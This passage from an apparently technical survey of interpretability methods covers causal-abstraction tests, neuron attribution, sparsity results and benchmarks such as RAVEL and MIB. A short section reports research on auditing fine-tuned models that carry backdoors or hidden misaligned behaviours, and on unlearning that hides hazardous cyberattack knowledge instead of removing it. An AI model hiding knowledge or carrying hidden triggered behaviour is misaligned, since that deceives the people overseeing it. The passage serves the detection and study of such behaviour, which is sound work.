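| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", and answers 1 if both are true. The other computes "only A" and "only B", and answers 1 if either is true. Swapping these intermediate values between inputs should affect the two algorithms differently. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping "A or B" should change the answer from 0 to 1, while swapping "only A" should leave it at 0. Yet both algorithms had an IIA of 1 in the same network. This is possible because each algorithm can be matched to different neurons, with a different rule for translating activations into 0s and 1s. In total, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and the network.

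The exact counts are unlikely to carry over to language models. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by an unnecessary connection, and a language model must handle far more varied inputs, which would rule out many candidates. But it also has vastly more groups of neurons that could match an algorithm by chance, too many to check them all.

Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, while someone who wants to understand it may need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a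 researcher who has found two algorithms with perfect scores needs a new intervention for which the algorithms predict different results.

### Neurons, subspaces and controls

The subspace illusion can in principle affect neurons too. Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, both have an activation of −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the output is n₁ − n₂. The output is always 0, so the network doesn't use grammatical number. Patching only n₁ from a plural source into a singular base gives the activations (1, −1) and an output of 2. Apart from scale, this is the two-coordinate example rotated by 45 degrees. Wu and colleagues likewise note that ordinary activation patching can produce the effects that Makelov and colleagues call illusions.

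The danger is much greater for learned subspaces. Someone who patches the neurons of a GPT-2 small MLP block one at a time has 3,072 candidates, and will be misled only if training happened to produce neurons whose effects cancel. DAS can combine all 3,072 activations with any weights, and it adjusts those weights to produce the predicted effect. Searching for the best group of neurons carries an intermediate risk.

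The nonlinear dilemma hardly affects single neurons, since there is no map to fit. Consistent with this, neuron-aligned maps generally scored lowest in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. But unnatural activations and non-uniqueness are problems for neurons too. Grant and colleagues' proof is about swapping individual coordinates, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches by searching groups of neurons.

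| Possible error | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The patch opens an unused route | Patch the whole component, then only the part of the direction that later weights read | Either patch has much less effect than the original one |
| The fitted map does the work | Fit it again on a randomly initialised copy, and test it on new names, wording and answer words | The random copy scores about as well, or the score collapses on the new data |
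| The patched activations are unnatural | Compare them with activations from ordinary runs, and repeat the test with values closer to those | The effect appears only far outside the natural range |
| Another explanation fits equally well | Score rival algorithms and other locations, and test swaps about which they disagree | A rival passes the same tests |

If patching a whole component has little effect, a direction within it is not necessarily illusory. Self-repair may reduce the effect, or the component may contain signals that really do cancel. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for how much of an effect may disappear before a direction counts as illusory.

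Makelov and colleagues also had evidence for their residual-stream direction that did not depend on the result of a swap. They calculated which direction at that point most strongly shifts the name-moving heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to supply the name-order signal also wrote to the DAS direction.

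## Interventions on individual MLP neurons

MLP neurons are already part of the model, so an experiment on one can't succeed merely because a flexible search built a direction with the expected effect. A researcher still has to choose which neurons to test, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them (32 layers of 14,336). The tempting method, picking the neurons whose activations follow the property of interest most closely, has a poor record.

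### Selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how selective the units of image classifiers were and how much the classifiers relied on them. Their measure of selectivity was

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, while a unit that is active only on dogs scores 1. They then ablated units and measured the damage to the network's performance. Selectivity turned out to be a poor predictor of the damage. On the whole, losing a clean detector for one class did no more harm than losing a unit with no obvious meaning.

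Part of the explanation is that a neuron's influence has two factors. If an intervention changes a neuron's activation from v′ to v, and the change is small, then the output measure m changes by about

(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. Selectivity concerns only the first factor. Suppose neuron A's activation rises by 4 when the subject of a sentence becomes plural, but its gradient is 0.01, so its effect is 0.04. Neuron B's activation rises by only 0.5, but its gradient is 0.8, so its effect is 0.4. Ranking the neurons by their recorded activations would put A far above B, although B's effect is ten times as large.

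Researchers call this product an attribution score. The backward pass, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all neurons at once, whereas patching each of Llama's neurons separately would take at least 459,000 runs for one pair of prompts.

### How to score a circuit

Arora and colleagues used attribution scores to find the neurons through which Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They worked with four sentence patterns from an existing benchmark:

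| Pattern | Prompt and verb | Altered prompt and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Subject inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Relative clause in between | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Prepositional phrase in between | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

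For each pattern, they computed scores on 300 pairs of prompts, took the k highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. The output measure m was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write m(M) for its value in the intact model, m(C) for its value when only the circuit keeps its own activations and every other neuron has its average, m(M∖C) for the reverse, and m(∅) for its value when all neurons have their averages. Then

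faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If it is 4.6 when only the circuit works normally, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it is 1.2 when everything except the circuit works normally, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. The name "completeness" is confusing because the ideal score is 0. Without the circuit, the model should do no better than it does with every neuron at its average.

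Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. Both tests are needed. In the network described earlier, the output is 1 if component a or component b is 1. A circuit containing only a is perfectly faithful, but its completeness is 1, the worst value, because b produces the same output without a.

Even a circuit with perfect scores explains only part of how a model handles subject-verb agreement. A test of MLP neurons ablates only those neurons, so the attention blocks keep running and can still carry information from the subject to the verb's position. Replacing activations with their averages also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. If a neuron is equally active on all of them, perhaps because a verb has to come next, ablation doesn't change its activation, so the circuit never needs to include it. The scores therefore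 apply only to the choice between two verb forms, not to everything the model needs to produce a verb.

### Finding the neurons in one backward pass

A gradient at a single point can poorly predict the effect of a large change in activation. Suppose m = ReLU(v − 2) and the activation v goes from 0 to 4, so that m rises by 2. The attribution score is 4 if the gradient is taken at v = 4, where it is 1, and 0 if it is taken at v = 0, where it is 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over points between the two activations. Half of those points lie below 2, where the gradient is 0, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2, which equals the actual change in m.

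Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients with ten points, which takes ten backward passes. As mentioned earlier, the circuits of MLP neurons found with this method were 100 times smaller than the circuits of MLP output coordinates, even though Llama has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates to choose from. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The hundredfold difference makes sense because each neuron adds its activation times a vector of 4,096 weights to the MLP's output, so preserving one neuron's effect may mean preserving thousands of output coordinates.

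They then switched to RelP, a method that they and another group developed at the same time. RelP computes gradients as if the model were much closer to linear, by holding some quantities fixed at their values on the current input.

| Operation | What RelP holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Attention | The weights each head gives to the different positions |
| Normalisation | The number by which it divides the vector |
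| SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) | The factor σ(z), which lies between 0 and 1 |

The one remaining nonlinear step is the multiplication in the gated MLP. With σ fixed at s, a neuron's activation is s·g·u, where g is its gate value and u is the value from the other up-projection. Multiplying g and u each by its own gradient gives s·g·u both times, so the two contributions add up to twice the true activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Without this correction, a path through three MLP blocks would get eight times its proper score.

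RelP takes one backward pass instead of ten. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness in the unmodified model, so RelP's linear approximation affects only which neurons they choose. If the approximation is bad, they could miss important neurons, but a useless circuit would still score poorly on faithfulness.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on average over the four patterns. This closed the remaining gap with SAE features, even though the test let SAE circuits include the part of the hidden vector that the features fail to reconstruct. The comparison uses the same method throughout and changes only the unit. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters also had much smaller circuits in MLP activations than in MLP outputs, and their neurons came close to SAE features.

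MLP neurons also gave smaller circuits than the other kinds of component when Arora and colleagues computed scores from the original prompts alone, with zero in place of the activation from the altered prompt. This held whether the test replaced the remaining activations with averages or zeros. The advantage over output coordinates therefore didn't depend on matched pairs of prompts, which matters for studying behaviour in ordinary text, where a researcher often has no minimal pair like "parent" and "parents".

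The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two items, so it covers somewhat fewer than 200 different neurons. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 in layer 19 is among the highest-scoring at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The circuit for this pattern also has a plausible order. At "secretaries" and "near", the top neurons are mostly in the middle layers and relate to the number of the noun. At "cars", where the model must choose the verb, the top neurons are mostly in the last few layers and relate to the number of the verb.

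The individual neurons are harder to interpret than this summary suggests. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17 is easy because its positive activations occur on plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron at "cars", in layer 30, activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Other members of the circuit have automated descriptions about the word "Times" or chemical production processes, with no mention of grammar. Perhaps those descriptions are poor, or perhaps the neurons have several functions and agreement is a minor one. Either way, a small circuit can include neurons that no one would have picked out from their descriptions.

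A small set of neurons can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron affects each later one, which gave up to half a million connections per sentence. They then removed the weakest connections and found that about 100,000 had to remain for faithfulness to exceed 80%. RelP did best in this test when it counted only direct effects and ignored those that passed through other MLP neurons. A circuit with 100,000 connections is too large for a person to read, so sparsity in neurons is only part of what a researcher would want from a circuit.

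In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuits they found for simple tasks were small, and single units in them often corresponded to simple concepts. However, the constraint made the model less capable, and a model trained to have readable circuits is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way.

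### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Agreement only requires a choice between two forms of one word. Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons can reveal intermediate steps of reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already traced these steps in another model, using learned features.

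For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the categories from the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels involve some interpretation. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group primarily to words ending in "un".

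They then multiplied the activations in one group by a constant α and let the model finish:

new activation = α × original activation

Setting α to 0 removes the neurons' contribution, setting it to 2 doubles the contribution, and a negative value reverses it. For each group, they chose a value between −4 and 4. Intervening on every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still answered with a state capital, but for a different state.

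The match between labels and effects is good evidence that the groups have different roles. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism, because the researchers selected them for having sensible descriptions and left out more than 200 others with high attribution scores. Setting neurons to four times their usual activation, with the sign reversed, may also push them far outside the range the model produces by itself. A stricter test would apply the same α to the same number of neurons with similar scores, chosen without looking at the descriptions.

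The experiment on a single neuron avoids some of these problems. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied α only between 0 and 2 across all 50 questions. In more than half of them, changing this neuron alone made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin".

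This neuron can't contain the knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it adds the same vector to the residual stream, apart from scale, whether the right answer is Austin or Sacramento. It could favour capitals over states in general, or cause later layers to retrieve a capital, but the particular capital has to come from elsewhere. A single neuron can thus control the kind of answer the model gives while many others determine the specific answer.

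For addition, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons with more specific roles. They gave the same model all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and tested whether a neuron's attribution score could separate, for example, problems whose answers end in 7 from the rest. They measured the probability that a random problem with an answer ending in 7 has a higher score than a random problem from the rest, so 0.5 would mean that the neuron doesn't separate them. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found neurons for which this probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They found other neurons that tracked the tens digit or whether the answer was odd or even.

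Earlier work had already found neurons for such properties in arithmetic. The new scores depend on each neuron's estimated contribution to the output, not just on its activation, so a neuron like A in the earlier example, which is selective but has almost no effect, would get very small scores on every problem and be left out of the circuit. Twelve other neurons are always active and so had high scores at many positions in every dataset. The researchers excluded them by hand. Such neurons are important but not selective, and removing one could damage almost any behaviour.

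### Removing the weak activations

A single task may need few neurons even if the model needs most of them for its predictions in general. Tigges and colleagues tested the general case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total at each layer. For every layer and token, the team kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. They did not alter one additional expert, which runs on every token.

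Removing 92.2% of the activations in this way raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are strongly positive (above the 97th percentile) or strongly negative (below the 3rd). Zeroing is a mild intervention here because it replaces the activations already closest to zero, unlike in the earlier example of a neuron with values of 3 and 5.

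The strongest 320 neurons differ from token to token, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable. The average loss can also be small even when the error on a few tokens is large.

Keeping only a layer's most active neurons can't show that neurons are better units than other directions until someone runs the same test in other coordinates. Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 4, 0, 0 and 0. Keeping only the strongest preserves everything. A rotation can turn the same vector into 2, 2, 2 and 2, and keeping one of those numbers preserves only a quarter of the squared length. If a layer's activity is concentrated in its neurons, random directions should do much worse than neurons at the same level of sparsity. If they did about as well, the layer would merely have more capacity than it needs.

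### The same test on 23 models

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. On 28 November 2026, a group posting as inneratom-ai published a reply that applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The reply is a forum post with a longer paper on the group's own site, and it has not been peer reviewed. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

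In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so larger models still had to keep more neurons.

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
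| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even the smallest model in the table needs 14,000 neurons for one token, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a researcher could understand a prediction by reading the few neurons that matter. This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that 200 neurons were enough for agreement. Those neurons only had to distinguish two forms of a verb, with averages supplying whatever the sentences had in common, while the loss test requires the neurons to support everything the model predicts about the next token.

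Some of the growth may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of a 2.9% rise is stricter for them in absolute terms. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large model's is 2, the permitted rises are 0.087 and 0.058. Repeating the measurement with the same absolute rise for every model would show how much of the growth remains.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the always-running expert included in the count, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all of them together instead, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. This is still sparse, and sparser than any of the Gemma 3 results, but the difference shows how much depends on which neurons count as candidates.

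The reply also gives a reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few different tokens, but each expert only receives the tokens that the router sends to it. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used. The router's choice in that model depends much less on which token it receives, so the objection may not apply.

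### Modes and simulated activations

We can know that a neuron's strong activations matter without knowing what they do. Cammarata audited neurons by looking for a common theme in what activates each one. Tigges and colleagues prioritize the neuron's function in the network. For different passages, they trace which earlier neurons drive the activation and which later ones use the output, then sort the resulting small circuits into clusters called modes. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron interacts with the same components in both.

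Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. The rest had a small number of modes. One neuron concerned with Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their position is less absolute than the title of the accompanying essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers can ignore a rare mode when they study what a neuron usually does, but not when they monitor it for rare and dangerous behaviour.

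Researchers have also used interventions to test descriptions of neurons. An AI agent runs experiments on a neuron and writes a description, and a second model uses only that description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The estimates then replace the real activations while the model being studied runs. If the estimates are accurate, that model should recover much of the performance it loses when the neuron is removed.

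Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 on some passages, and the best possible substitute would restore 0.008 of this. A substitute that restores 0.004 scores 50%. The descriptions averaged 73% in the range of strong activations. This test is more demanding than the 2023 one, which only required estimates to correlate with the recorded activations, because it weights errors by how much they affect the model's loss.

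The score measures the quality of a neuron's description but not the neuron's importance. It compares the estimates with the damage from ablating the same neuron, so a neuron that hardly affects the model can score as well as an important one. Both the quality of the description and the importance of the neuron matter to someone who wants to explain a behaviour.

In a final test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Tigges and colleagues report that such text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only listed accidental features of the top examples would probably not lead to stronger ones. But the test only measures a neuron's strongest responses, so a description could pass while missing a second kind of text that activates the neuron more weakly.

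### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron may be active on many unrelated texts and still have one consistent effect, because its output is always the same vector multiplied by its activation. In work they did in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap therefore interpret this vector, using a tool they call the J-lens. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

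In a gated MLP, interpreting w requires checking the sign of the neuron's activation. The Llama neuron described earlier, which helps to produce "John" for both John the Ripper and the Gospel writer, has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w rather than w. Someone who interpreted w alone would wrongly conclude that the neuron lowers the score of "John".

Shone and Dunlap set out to answer three common objections to studying neurons, one of which is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing, because a neuron that is active on texts about cats and texts about tax law can pass their test if what it adds has a single meaning. The figure also depends on what the J-lens can detect.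 The J-lens could miss part of an output vector that matters to a later layer but doesn't correspond to any recognisable concept.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A researcher could therefore compare neurons in different layers directly, without fitting a translation between them. The finding also counts against another objection, that each layer might use its own code, which would make an interpretation of one layer's vectors useless at the next. If layers used different codes, adding a neuron's output at a different layer should change its effect. The shared residual stream makes a common code plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because training could have led later layers to re-encode everything they received.

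The researchers largely accept the remaining objection, that models spread facts over many neurons, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. They add that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret the parts of a distributed fact. This would explain why ROME, which treats a pattern over a whole layer's neurons as the key to a fact, can work even though single neurons in that layer have meanings. It also limits what ablating one neuron can reveal, since removing any one of many contributors may leave the answer unchanged.

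In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts. They report that adding this vector even where the neuron would be inactive steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Choosing the neuron still takes work, which an AI agent or a simple search does using the texts that activate each neuron and the vector it adds.

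Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning. This is possible because fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights without renumbering the neurons, while learned features may need a new dictionary. Some of their test models had backdoors, which produce a hidden behaviour when a particular trigger is present. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and that looking at neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

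A related case study examined unlearning, which tries to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. A model can fail a quiz on this knowledge either because it has lost the knowledge or because it blocks its use. Shone and Dunlap conclude from changes in individual neurons that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Ravichander and colleagues' warning about probes applies in reverse here, since a model may still contain information that it doesn't use in its answers.

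### Controls for claims about neurons

Claims about a few neurons can be wrong even when researchers haven't fitted a direction. With 459,000 candidates, some neurons will have large effects on any small set of prompts by chance, so the prompts used to choose neurons can't also be used to test them. Arora and colleagues held out 40 pairs for each sentence pattern, but those pairs followed the same templates. Showing that a neuron carries grammatical number in general would require testing it on sentences with other structures.

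A comparison group should resemble the chosen neurons in everything except the supposed function. Random neurons make a weak comparison because most are nearly inactive on any given token, so ablating them does nothing. Neurons from the same layers with activations of similar size are a better choice. The always-active neurons in Llama are also a useful comparison, since ablating one might change an answer just by disrupting the model. If the chosen neurons handle state capitals, changing them should affect answers about capitals much more than answers about rivers.

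Setting a neuron's activation to zero can reverse or exaggerate its signal, so a result is much more reliable if it also appears when the activation is replaced with its average and with values from another prompt. In a gated MLP, researchers also have to check which sign the activation has in ordinary runs, or they may test a value that the neuron never takes.

A neuron can contribute to a model's answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer, which is easy to overlook. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and everything else contributes −3.5. The total is 2.5, so the model answers correctly. Removing any two of the six lowers the total to 0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged, and removing a third lowers it to −0.5, which flips the answer.

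All 20 groups of three neurons pass the test. A researcher who finds one group and stops looking may report that the model stores the fact in those three neurons, although the other three pass the test too. Measuring either faithfulness or completeness would expose this error. The logit difference is −3.5 with all six neurons removed and −0.5 with any three of them working, so a group of three scores 3/6 = 0.5 on both measures, while a perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. With a dozen candidate neurons, she can also test all 4,096 combinations, but the number doubles with every neuron she adds.

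## The same tests applied to neurons, learned features and subspaces

To rank neurons against learned features and subspaces, researchers have to test them all on the same task and score them with the same metric. Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features this way. Two benchmarks make such comparisons on the narrower task of changing one piece of information in a hidden vector without changing the rest.

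### Moving Paris to Asia

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each of which has several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. If a researcher has found the part of the vector that holds the continent, copying it from the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city" into the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should change the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

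Each of these requirements has its own score:

- Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value of the target attribute
- Iso = share of swaps after which the model keeps the base's value of another attribute, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Without Iso, a researcher could do well by copying the whole vector, which turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect.

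Huang and colleagues compared methods on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the entity's name, so what they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. One method, differential binary masking (DBM), learns which coordinates to copy. Its mask is like that of Boundless DAS, but there is no rotation and each coordinate has its own learned entry. Training pushes the entries towards 0 or 1 and rewards swaps that produce the source's attribute. DAS is trained on the same signal but learns directions. Each method also has a multi-task version, whose training also rewards leaving the other attributes unchanged.

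The remaining methods do not learn from swaps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. A sparse autoencoder learned 16,384 features from Wikipedia sentences. A linear probe then picked the PCA directions and autoencoder features that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe is used to find a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to decode.

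The table gives each method's Disentangle score in its best layer, as a percentage.

| What the swap copies | Entities not used in training | Prompts not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| The adversarial probe's subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coordinates (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Coordinates, multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
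| A subspace (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace, multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A score near 50 is poor. On prompts that the model answers correctly, leaving the vector unchanged gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for a score of 50. A swap that always changed every attribute would also score 50. Only the subspaces from DAS score clearly higher.

The cleanest comparison of units is between DBM and DAS, because they use the same training signal, token and choice of layers. DAS scored 4.3 points higher on new entities and 7.5 points higher on new prompts. Between the multi-task versions, the gaps were 6.4 and 11.7 points. This is good evidence that learned directions separate attributes better than sets of residual-stream coordinates do. But DAS also has far more weights to adjust. Multi-task DAS did well with a subspace that had 4% as many dimensions as the vector, or about 160 directions.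 Those directions have about 670,000 weights in total, while the DBM mask has 4,096 entries.

The low score of the SAE features is harder to interpret. They were selected with a probe, whereas the coordinates were selected based on the results of swaps, and features that predict an attribute need not be the ones the model uses. Intervening on SAE features also replaces the hidden vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can damage other attributes.

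None of the methods could isolate certain attributes. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary DAS to swap a city's continent, its time zone also changed in 62% of cases. The multi-task version largely fixed this but could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on labels or swaps had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model. The test may also be too strict. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. If Llama works out the continent from the country, even a perfect intervention on the country will change the continent too and fail the test.

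### One mask for coordinates and SAE features

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features more fairly in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates the variables of a causal model. The researchers selected coordinates, principal components and features of publicly available SAEs in the same way, with a learned mask, and compared all three with DAS and with swaps of the whole vector.

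The tasks are multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, two-digit addition, RAVEL's questions about cities, and the two-name choice task that Makelov and colleagues also used. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model is tested on every task.

For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is right, while the source labels them K, L, M and N, and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "L". A method that confuses the two variables will get at least one of these wrong.

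The score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), except for the task with names, which uses the error in predicting a logit difference. The table gives selected results in percent, averaged over layers, with the result for the best layer in brackets.

| Model and variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, position of the right colour | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
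| Llama, letter of the right colour | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Llama, a city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Gemma, a city's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Llama, the carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Gemma, the carry in addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

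The MIB team concluded that DAS is best and that SAE features are no better than standard coordinates. Their full results suggest that SAE features are worse. Averaged over layers, coordinates scored higher than SAE features in all 16 cases where the team tested both on the same model and variable. In the best layer, coordinates won 13 of the 16, and SAE features won the other three by one point each. DAS beat coordinates in 17 of 18 cases when averaged over layers, but in only 13 of 18 in the best layer.

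Scores at the best layer can hide differences between units. Even the whole-vector swap scores 100 for the letter, because copying the last token's vector after the final layer always produces the source's answer. The position of the right option is a much better test, because the model has to combine it with the letters in the base prompt.

SAE features may have done worse than coordinates partly because the mask had to be learned over more of them, with too few examples to select them well. On RAVEL's attributes, which had 100,000 training examples, SAE features trailed coordinates by 1 to 4 points on average. On the two multiple-choice tasks, which had 110 and 2,251 examples, they trailed by 6 to 14 points. But they also trailed by 9 points on Llama's carry, which had 34,400 examples, so a lack of data can't explain the whole gap.

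The coordinates' success is also odd, since the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred coordinates. Training may favour them slightly, as de Varda and colleagues found, or a mask may work passably in almost any set of perpendicular directions. Applying the same mask to a randomly rotated vector would distinguish these explanations. The principal components are only a rough substitute for that control, because their quality depends on the data used to calculate them.

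*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from an open competition on the same benchmark. One team entered the track for causal variables, with two methods that add a nonlinear step to DAS. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler method raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. On the carry, it scored 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

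Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the problem Sutter and colleagues described. This is less likely here because the simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, and because the flexible one uses its extra network only during training, so the map the benchmark tested may have been much less powerful. Fitting both methods to a randomly initialised Llama would test this more directly.

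### Switching on a task with 64 coordinates

Both benchmarks favour learned directions over coordinates. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about steering, which means changing activations to produce a desired behaviour. The aim was to get a model to perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without examples in the prompt.

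Their "neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs at the last token. For each coordinate i, they calculated dᵢ, its average activation on prompts with ten examples minus its average on prompts with none. The intervention then adds a multiple of this difference:

new activation = old activation + sᵢdᵢ

Most of the strengths sᵢ are zero. To find the nonzero ones, the method first uses gradients, with corrections similar to those in RelP, to estimate which coordinates would raise the right answer's logit most. It then repeatedly adjusts the set of coordinates and their strengths to make the right answers more likely.

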